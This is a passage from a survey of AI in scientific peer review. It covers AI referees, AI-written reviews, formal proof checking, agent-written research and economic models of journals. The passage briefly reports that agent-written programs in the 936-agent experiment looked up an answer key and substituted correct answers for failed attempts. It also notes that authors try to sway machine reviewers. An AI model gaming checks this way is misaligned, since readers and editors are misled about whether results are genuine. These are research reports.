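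About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among referees and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance badly. People also found the reviews too long and noticed that the AI had misread some equations and tables.

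The ratings are probably biased in the AI's favour. People knew which reviews the AI had written and chose whether to respond. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Disappointed authors had more reason to resent a referee who had given their paper a low score than a program that had given no score, and authors did favour the AI more strongly than committee members did.

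Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a language model make 783 alterations to papers from the previous year's conference, each designed to introduce one weakness. The full system identified 64% of these weaknesses, compared with 43% for a model given a single instruction. The full system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The step devoted to significance had detected 53% of the weaknesses in that category, so the system left some problems it had detected out of the final review.

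Human referees caught between 21% and 32% of the planted errors in the medical trials. This does not show that the AI is twice as good, because the two tests used different kinds of errors, a language model judged whether the AI had caught them, and no human referees read the papers altered for the AI's test.

### AI criticisms compared with human ones

For Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of the same papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms. GPT-5.2 did best, with 60% of its criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human referee on each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro performed about as well as that referee.

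But the researchers had limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reports averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reports 8.8. If the best-rated referees wrote reports of average length, they made about four good criticisms per paper (48% of 8.8), while GPT-5.2 made about two and a half (60% of 4.2). An author who wants to know everything that is wrong with a paper might prefer the longer human report.

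The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human referee, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The scientists identified 16 recurring weaknesses, three of which caused most of the incorrect criticisms: lack of knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerating minor problems.

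About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human referee had raised, so an editor can learn something by adding an AI review. A second and third would add less. On a measure of how often two reviewers made the same point, pairs of AI reviewers scored 21% and pairs of human referees 3%. Suppose that each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a particular error:

- three reviewers who err independently all miss it 6% of the time (0.4³)
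- three reviewers with identical blind spots all miss it 40% of the time

Newer models make fewer mistakes. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews that well-paid academics had written for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers comments on their drafts. The AI reviews were better on every measure, contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging, and former journal editors judged a sample. Because AI judges may favour AI prose, King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

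King and Worthington's result concerns advice to authors, since rapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author rather than concentrate on whether a journal should accept the paper. They did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. They also cite two journal comparisons that disagree. In one, human referees for 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing who had written each review.

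### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Many referees had begun using AI without waiting for organisers to arrange it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, received nearly 20,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 7,000 two years earlier. Lee (2026) reports in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that the detection company Pangram flagged 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews, or about 16,000, as entirely AI-generated. If these were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, about 61% of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴).

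False alarms probably explain little of this. At the error rate found in the independent test of Pangram's detector, they would account for fewer than 76 of the 75,800. That rate may not apply exactly to conference reviews, for which Lee gives no error rate. The detector also can't show how much work the referee did. It could flag a review by someone who studied the paper for three hours and had a chatbot turn the notes into prose, as well as one by someone who pasted in the paper and submitted whatever came back.

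At AAAI, committee members knew which review came from a machine and could discount it. But an unlabelled AI review counts as an independent expert's opinion, so if two referees on a paper use the same model, the editor may mistake one model's output for agreement between two people. Some authors have also tried to sway machine reviewers in their favour.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can leave one part of refereeing, checking proofs, almost entirely to a computer. They write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, in steps so basic that a program can verify each one. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean, the most popular such language, and Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics.

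In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this version had passed a formal check by 10 November 2026.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow, expert work. In May 2026, a Meta paper that claimed to have translated 26 textbooks turned out to be full of errors. By September, Anthropic's AI agents could translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company had cut this to 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

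Taylor explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. When authors do this before submitting, referees can spend less time checking individual steps and more time judging whether the theorem is interesting.

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

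A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept an argument that Fermat knew in the seventeenth century. An expert would notice either mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's version of the classification theorem relies on about 5,600 crucial lines. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the lines that define the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

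An independent person also has to run the code. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof.

Lean cannot determine whether a theorem matters. In their October 2026 post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues supported large-scale formalisation but objected to calls for doing it as fast as possible. They wrote that formalisation done badly would be "at best, a waste of resources".

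Outside mathematics, proof checkers can verify only the mathematical parts of a paper. Bichler and Gopal, for example, used Lean to check selected algebraic steps in their mathematical model of journals and listed the results that still depend on written proofs. Lean could not check whether real authors and editors behave as the model assumes.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. Much checking remains because only some came with formal proofs. The manuscripts offered solutions or progress on 372 problems, roughly 9% of those the company had given its model, according to figures in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

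According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. But for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, offers a proof of an algebra conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. Quanta Magazine gives a lower figure, with formal proofs for about a third of the results, which may be because some of the code leaves out the main theorem.

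According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error (such as a plus in place of a minus) invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had translated it.

The three papers were only 0.4% of the release, but OpenAI withdrew them within a day, before anyone could have read the whole set. Around 400 papers had no code. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each of these, a hypothetical figure, one person would need 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The case also shows how an error can spread when an AI system builds on its own unchecked results.

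Buzzard had no reason to expect the papers with code to fail his tests, but in November nobody had yet applied all the tests to many of them. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported, the day after the release, that the mathematicians advising OpenAI had called it "the beginning, not the completion".

### Separate venues for AI-written papers

Most journals and conferences do not accept an AI system as an author. In 2025 James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues organised Agents4Science, an online conference for papers by AI systems. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it drew 315 submissions and 1,800 registrations. AI systems and people both reviewed the papers. The organisers made the submissions and reviews public, so researchers could compare what each kind of reviewer had noticed.

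The AI Scientist is a system that proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. Ma notes that a paper by its second version scored above the average human acceptance threshold at an ordinary venue, an ICLR workshop. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference and are usually easier to get into than the main programme. NeurIPS committees disagreed about half of the papers they accepted, so one success at a workshop is weak evidence that the system reliably writes good papers. *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), a University of British Columbia notice about the team's paper in *Nature*, acknowledges that the system could so far do only computer science research.

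Ordinary venues can also reject AI-written papers for their presentation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two papers by AI agents that NeurIPS would have rejected without review because both ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit. One had no figures in its main text, while the human paper on the same question had 15. Yet the agents had supplied a single script to reproduce all their results, and had dropped attractive early claims when the evidence went against them.

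### The 936-agent experiment

The largest experiment with a separate venue ran for twelve weeks in 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 human laboratories set 936 AI agents to work on a shared preprint server, where the agents produced 936 studies. People chose the topics and supplied the computers but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies tested small language models, so other agents could check a result by rerunning the code.

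Only 22.6% of the agents' studies supported their main hypothesis, whereas research that Lee cites found positive results in more than 80% of published papers by humans. Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory had openly corrected something they had claimed. But in 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents wrongly treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small study can easily miss a real effect.

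Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) summed up the findings too simply, describing the agents' work as more rigorous than human research but with far fewer novel concepts. Two AI judges compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints and scored the agents' work about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for repeating experiments. The other 34 did no better than the human authors.

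The same judges rated the human preprints only 0.39 points higher on novelty. The gap looked much wider when the researchers compared 166 human papers with 125 agent studies on continual learning, or how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They found a new method, phenomenon or other concept in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies. But leading conferences had already selected those human papers, and the agents' studies had gone through no similar selection. A fairer comparison would use all human submissions, including rejected ones.

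### Sixteen flawed drafts

In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. Its AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The referees read only a paper's text and did not run its code.

The journal tested these referees on 16 flawed drafts and on corrected versions of the same drafts. They flagged 11 of the flawed drafts and 10 of the corrected ones. The detection rate of 69% sounds respectable, but the false-alarm rate was 62.5%, so a flag gave the editor almost no information:

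odds that a flagged draft is flawed = odds beforehand × (11/16 ÷ 10/16) = odds beforehand × 1.1

| Flawed drafts among all submissions | Flawed among flagged drafts | Flawed among unflagged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 45% |
| 20% | 22% | 17% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 4.2% |

If a journal received 100 papers, 20 of them flawed, the referees would flag about 64. An editor who rejected all 64 would stop about 14 flawed papers and lose 50 sound ones.

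The test used only 16 pairs of drafts, so the true rates could be quite different. The referees' false alarms were also partly justified. The corrected drafts admitted a limitation that the flawed ones had hidden, and the referees raised the same objection to both. The limitation was real in each case, but readers of a corrected draft could allow for it. The AAAI test with planted weaknesses counted only detections, so its 64% cannot show whether that system would have objected just as often to sound papers.

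The agents caught mistakes more reliably when they read the code. When the referees stopped work because the journal had run out of credit, the AI editor read the code behind three waiting papers and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program had looked up the answer key, and another had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. These tests overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only referees were therefore useful for suggesting what to test, though their flags were a poor basis for rejecting papers.

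### Records of data, code and models

An editor can run these checks only if the authors have kept the code and data. Journals have traditionally archived the paper itself, but readers of AI-written research also need a provenance record that lists the data, code, exact model version, instructions and model output behind each result.

The 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the files they came from. According to Maier, agents that recomputed main findings from those files reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms that the agents reported their output accurately, but such a check would not catch badly designed experiments or the agents' misreadings of negative results.

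*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released seeds or execution traces. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace records what the program did during a run. Without them, another researcher who runs the same code and gets a different answer may be unable to tell whether chance or a mistake caused the difference. The survey also recommends that the system that produces a claim should not be the only one to approve it.

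*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a paper that Claude researched and wrote under a human author's direction, keeps a fuller record. It names the model versions and archives every review word for word, including the refusals. It numbers each planned change of method and records what was known at the time. The main study went through 21 rounds of review, and the twentieth still found substantive problems, some of which came from earlier repairs. Readers can follow this process, but they cannot assume that a human expert agreed with the paper's judgements, because no person rated or adjudicated anything in it.

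Ma proposes that authors record the argument as well, in a format called a blueprint. They would list their claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and mark which evidence supports which claim. A referee could then check each link between evidence and claim without reconstructing the argument from the prose. Authors would have to do this extra work for every paper, and dividing up an argument well takes expert judgement.

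A record of how a result was produced matters less for a proof than for an experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the unreleased model that wrote the 722 manuscripts, but a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. A reader who doubts an experiment on a company's model may need the same model to repeat it. If the company has withdrawn that model, the version number identifies it but isn't enough to repeat the experiment.

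## Economic models of peer review when papers are cheap to write, 2025–2026

When a journal changed its rules in the past, other things usually changed at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the new rules. In a mathematical model, an economist can make papers easier to write, hold everything else constant, and work out how authors, editors and referees would respond. The answer depends on the model's assumptions, so a model can show that easier writing could do a certain kind of damage, and under what conditions, but not that it has done so.

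Models of how growing submissions affect journals are older than chatbots. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes one by Tan and colleagues in which a journal improves as it receives more submissions, up to a saturation point, and then gets worse. Newer models examine what happens when AI reduces the effort needed to produce a submission.

### Substance against presentation

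Bichler and Gopal start from these assumptions:

- An author divides effort between substance, x, and presentation, y.
- A journal endorses the paper with probability e(π₀ + sₓx + s_y y). Here e is how intensively experts assess papers, π₀ sets a starting chance, and sₓ and s_y are how strongly referees respond to substance and to presentation.
- The effort costs the author (χx² + 2ρxy + κy²) ÷ 2θ. The author's ability is θ, χ and κ are the costs of substance and presentation, and ρ measures how far the two compete for the author's time.
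- The author could instead use a platform that runs the same automated checks but endorses nothing.

Let A be the author's total reward for another unit of substance and B the reward for another unit of presentation. Authors add effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

χx + ρy = θA

ρx + κy = θB

Multiplying the upper equation by κ and the lower one by ρ, then subtracting, gives

x = θ(κA − ρB) ÷ (χκ − ρ²)

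The journal's endorsement raises A in proportion to sₓ and B in proportion to s_y. Authors therefore put more substance into a paper for the journal than for the platform only if κsₓ is greater than ρs_y, or

s_y ÷ sₓ < κ ÷ ρ

When presentation becomes easier, κ falls, which lowers the threshold on the right. The same condition holds if the journal accepts a fixed share of papers, ranked by a weighted sum of substance and presentation.

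In an invented example, θ and χ are both 1 and ρ is 0.5. The platform's readers give rewards of A = 2 and B = 1.2. The journal's referees value presentation as highly as substance, so endorsement adds 0.5 to each.

| Cost of presentation (κ) | Threshold (κ ÷ ρ) | Substance on the platform | Substance at the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.87 | 2.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The referees' ratio is 1 in both rows, but the journal encourages substance when presentation is difficult and discourages substance when presentation is easy. This happens because authors put five times as much effort into presentation when it is easy (3.0 instead of 0.6).

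The result depends heavily on ρ. If a chatbot can polish a draft in minutes, presentation hardly competes for the author's time, so ρ also falls and the threshold may rise. Bichler and Gopal acknowledge that easy polish displaces no substance when ρ is zero. AI also reduces the effort of coding and data analysis, which increases substance in their model. Their warning therefore applies best to presentation that still takes an author's time, such as reframing a paper for each new journal.

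### Why ignoring polish takes a commitment

Bichler and Gopal show that sensible referees may give polish more weight when it becomes easier to produce. If all the papers are genuine, abler authors produce more substance and more polish, so polish helps a referee estimate substance that is hard to see. When polish becomes easier to produce, abler authors add more of it, and the referee's best estimate can give it more weight. In one of their examples, cutting κ, the difficulty of producing polish, from 2 to 0.3 raises that weight from 0.03 to about 0.45.

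That is still well below the threshold in the example. They also construct a case in which the journal ends up reducing substance, but in that case presentation costs 1/250 as much as substance. They conclude only that referees' good sense does not necessarily solve the problem.

A referee can judge papers more accurately by treating polish as a sign of quality, but authors respond by polishing more. A journal that commits to ignoring polish chooses less accurately among the papers it has, but gives authors more reason to work on substance. The loss is small when referees read carefully. Bichler and Gopal suggest a review form on which referees state the contribution, its importance and the evidence before they recommend a decision. This would probably help authors with good results and awkward English, and disadvantage those who write unusually well.

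The exception in these models is a journal that receives many poor papers that are more polished than the good ones. Polish can then become a warning sign, and referees who mark it down do better than those who ignore it.

### How a journal's credibility can collapse

Bichler and Gopal then let authors choose where to submit. They define a journal's credibility as the share of genuine contributions among the papers it endorses:

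credibility = N ÷ (N + ψZ)

N is the number of genuine papers submitted, and Z is the number of poor papers that reach referees. ψ is how often referees endorse a poor paper relative to a genuine one. Good authors value the journal's endorsement less when its credibility falls, and they dislike waiting while referees deal with poor papers.

In their numerical example, there is at most 1 unit of genuine papers, referees can review 1.5 units in total, and they endorse poor papers as often as genuine ones (ψ = 1). The last column is calculated from the other two.

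| Poor papers | Genuine papers submitted | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 0.68 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Slightly more | 0 | 0% |

Each good author who leaves makes the journal's endorsement worth less to those who remain. Past a certain point, departures cause further departures, and the journal loses all its remaining good authors at once. Removing the poor papers later may not bring the good authors back, because nobody gains by being the first to return to a journal whose endorsement is worthless.

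A journal's average quality is a poor warning signal. Longer delays drive away the less able genuine authors first, so the average paper by those who stay can improve even as science as a whole produces less. Bichler and Gopal advise editors to track how many poor papers they endorse and who still submits.

The example is severe. If referees never endorse poor papers, the journal has delays but keeps its credibility. Gartenberg and colleagues' data suggest that *Organization Science* is far from ψ = 1. Its editors invited revisions of papers with mostly AI-written abstracts about 27% as often as of papers with little or no AI writing, though AI writing is only a rough stand-in for poor work. Collapse is also not inevitable as papers become easier to write. In another of Bichler and Gopal's examples, the number of poor papers levels off below 0.2 and the journal survives.

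### Achim's verification bottleneck

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim finds that reviewing can deteriorate even if the number of authors never grows. He assumes that only researchers know how good their work is. Each researcher chooses a paper's scope, meaning how extensive and ambitious it is. The editor can see the scope and decides how deeply referees should examine papers of each scope. Referees volunteer more time when they expect each hour to contribute more to sound knowledge. AI makes it easier to produce papers of greater scope, but an hour of refereeing is as burdensome for the referee as before.

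Suppose strong groups usually report ten experiments and weak groups can produce only two. The editor can reserve the deepest reviews for papers with ten experiments and be fairly confident that strong groups wrote them. Once AI lets weak groups produce ten, the editor can demand twenty, but referees then have to check all twenty. Achim proves that preserving a fixed advantage for the stronger papers would eventually require more referee time than any finite supply could provide.

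The editor's best response is to make reviews more alike, giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak ones more, to make imitation less attractive. An average hour of refereeing then verifies less knowledge, so referees volunteer fewer hours, which reduces verified knowledge further. Under one set of Achim's assumptions, if 10% more referee time would yield about 5% more verified knowledge, the drop in referee hours makes a small initial loss about a third larger.

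In this model, verified knowledge starts to decline only once research becomes easy enough to produce, and nobody has estimated where that point lies. The decline may also level off. Society could still gain overall, because research would take fewer resources. The decline happens because authors know more than editors do about the quality of their papers. If editors could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge.

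Achim assumes that researchers always benefit from deeper scrutiny, because it can establish more of what they found. This is hard to accept for weak papers. An author who suspects that a paper is wrong would presumably prefer a referee who skims it, and would have less reason to imitate papers that get deep reviews.

### More submissions, less accurate reviews

Bergstrom and Gross model a different loop, which does depend on the number of submissions. A prestigious journal has room for a fixed share of all papers, and a large journal publishes the rest. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and referees' scores are also imperfect. An author tries the prestigious journal if

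chance of acceptance > cost of trying ÷ reward for success

If acceptance is worth five times the time and effort of submitting a paper, anyone with more than a 20% chance of acceptance submits. Halving that time and effort lowers the threshold to 10%. AI can reduce the work of preparing a submission, but researchers still have to wait for a decision.

When referees are less accurate, weak papers are more likely to be accepted, so more authors submit them. Editors must then give good referees more work or recruit less suitable ones, which reduces accuracy further. This loop also prolongs a temporary surge in submissions, because the poor reviewing it causes continues to attract hopeful authors for a while after the initial extra papers stop.

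Having several prestigious journals increases the refereeing burden, because rejected authors can try the next one. In an extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can keep submitting forever. Only those with good enough papers submit, and all of them eventually succeed, so refereeing serves only to discourage everyone else from submitting. A paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal needs five submissions on average, and referees have to read it each time.

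Bergstrom and Gross treat the quality of each paper as fixed, so they cannot show whether authors would prepare papers less carefully as reviewing gets worse.

### Fees and quotas

According to Achim's summary, Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) show that well-chosen submission fees can prevent the welfare losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. A fee discourages authors who expect to be rejected. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged submission fees in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Fourie points out that if authors respond to one journal's fee by taking their papers to the next, total refereeing falls only if they also try fewer journals or choose ones that ask for fewer reports. It also falls if they give up on publishing the paper.

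A flat fee would not solve Achim's imitation problem, because authors pay it for large and small papers alike. He proposes charging more for larger papers. If a weak author would gain 3 from imitating a strong author's larger paper, and the strong author gains 5 from writing it, a surcharge of 4 deters only the weak one. This assumes that both can pay, but a strong independent researcher might be unable to afford a surcharge that a weak, well-funded group could pay easily.

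Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares fees with quotas that leave referees the same amount of work. He assumes authors can correctly rank their own papers. The table applies his formulas to a case in which each author has ten papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and referees can handle an average of two papers per author.

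| Policy | Papers per richer author | Papers per poorer author | Average value of papers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Quota of two | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Fee that burdens everyone equally | 2 on average | 2 on average | 0.90 |
| Fee that burdens half the authors twice as much | 4 on average | 0 | 0.80 |

A submission fee works better when it burdens all authors equally, because someone with three excellent papers can submit all three. It works worse when it burdens half the authors twice as much, because it must then be so high that the poorer half submit nothing, not even their best work, and the richer half fill the space with weaker papers. A venue could waive the fee for authors without funding, but staff would have to check who qualified.

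A quota hurts authors who have more good papers than it allows. Independent researchers get the same allowance as professors, which is fairer than a fee, though a professor may have colleagues who can submit joint papers under their own allowance, as arXiv's rules permit. Some evidence supports Lawford's assumption about ranking. He cites a study of another machine-learning conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than referees' scores did, although authors greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance.

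The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript submissions are up thats good right* (2025) argues that if authors submit for free, publishers have to recover the cost of reviewing through publication charges or subscriptions. Libraries and authors whose papers are accepted then pay for reviewing the rejected ones.

### Desk rejection, AI screening and paid referees

In the cases that Bergstrom and Gross examined, desk rejection at a single journal gave readers better papers, left referees with less to read, and meant fewer authors wasted time on hopeless submissions. But it makes more work for editors and hurts authors whose good papers are misjudged. Unknown authors are at particular risk if editors rely on names when they are unsure. Bergstrom and Gross also expect editors to desk-reject too few papers when journals share referees, because the editor who requests a report gets all the benefit, while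 the referee's fatigue affects every journal.

Desk rejection is less useful if editors can't quickly tell strong papers from weak ones. In the editors' panel *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Xie reported that careful authors could use AI to improve their presentation, which made papers harder to reject at the first screening and sent more of them to associate editors.

Cheap AI screening could help, but its value depends on which papers it removes. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from sound but minor ones, which a program that checks for errors cannot remove. If a journal receives 100 flawed papers and 300 minor ones, detecting an extra 1% of the minor papers saves referees three times as much work as detecting an extra 1% of the flawed ones. The advantage is larger if detection deters more submissions of minor papers than of flawed ones.

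UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a summary of a model of journal operations, explains that an AI screening program can help even if it is less reliable than a person, as long as it takes over routine work and leaves referees more time for difficult judgements. It can also do harm through shared errors and false confidence. The venue pays for the computing, while false alarms harm researchers whose papers are sound but unusual.

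Referees can also use AI to avoid work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models authors who use AI to polish papers and referees who use it to write plausible reports. In the model, referees' effort drops suddenly once AI is capable enough. Authors benefit because they no longer have to compete so hard, but editors learn less from the reports.

Paying referees would directly address the shortage of referees. Bergstrom and Gross argue that wages could keep reviewing accurate as submissions rise, which would break the loop they describe, though some volunteers might stop if they thought the pay too low. Non-profit journals would have to pass the cost to authors or subscribers. Achim models a market in which authors buy referees' hours, and finds that cheaper research would then increase the total gain to society. However, no author in his model is short of money, so we cannot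 use it to predict what would happen to good researchers who cannot afford a review. Payment by the hour also gives referees no reason to be careful.

### What the models leave out

The models' largest omission is AI that can judge significance well. Bichler and Gopal allow AI to filter out minor papers, but people set the criteria and take responsibility for the endorsement, though the model does not assume that people judge significance more accurately than AI. Achim assumes that AI leaves the cost of a referee's hour unchanged. An AI system that reliably identified important papers would relieve the shortage in both models and bring Achim's closer to the case in which editors see quality directly and cheaper research does no harm.

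Authors might learn to write for such a system, though. Achim's result about better early information requires a signal that authors cannot manipulate. Ma also argues, informally, that paper mills can keep using worse AI systems even as the best ones improve, because the mills only need papers that look plausible. At AAAI, the AI reviewer was worst at detecting planted weaknesses in significance, which suggests that the omission was still reasonable in early 2026. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so it may not stay reasonable for long.

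Bichler and Gopal also assume that most poor papers come from a separate group of mass producers. They do not analyse a capable scientist who writes several minor papers instead of one good one, though that may be a common response when papers take less work to write.

### Predictions that existing data could test

Referees at the machine-learning conference ICLR score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. Bichler and Gopal compared referees of the same paper, using 150,634 reviews of 38,256 submissions from 2024 to 2026. In 2024 and 2025, a referee's presentation score was linked to the overall rating 37% to 41% as strongly as the contribution score was. This does not measure s_y ÷ sₓ, because a referee who likes a paper may raise all its scores, and clear writing can make good evidence easier to recognise. Editors could run a better test by giving referees versions of a paper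 that differ only in polish.

The loop described by Bergstrom and Gross requires reviews to become less accurate as each referee's load rises. The repeated committees at NeurIPS do not test this properly, because the number of referees grew almost as fast as submissions. A journal whose submissions doubled while its pool of referees stayed the same would be a better test, if its editors could measure accuracy independently.

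Referees have become less likely to accept invitations, which fits Achim's prediction, but much of the decline happened before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence. A stronger test would compare the hours referees volunteer in fields where AI has made research much easier to produce with the hours they volunteer in fields where it has not.

Collapse would be the easiest prediction to recognise. Editors could check for it using the records they already hold of submissions, decisions, turnaround times and authors' histories. If Bichler and Gopal are right, a journal in trouble should lose its less established authors first, while the average paper by those who stay looks at least as good as before. The remaining good authors should then leave suddenly, and they should not return even if a new fee or quota removes the poor submissions.
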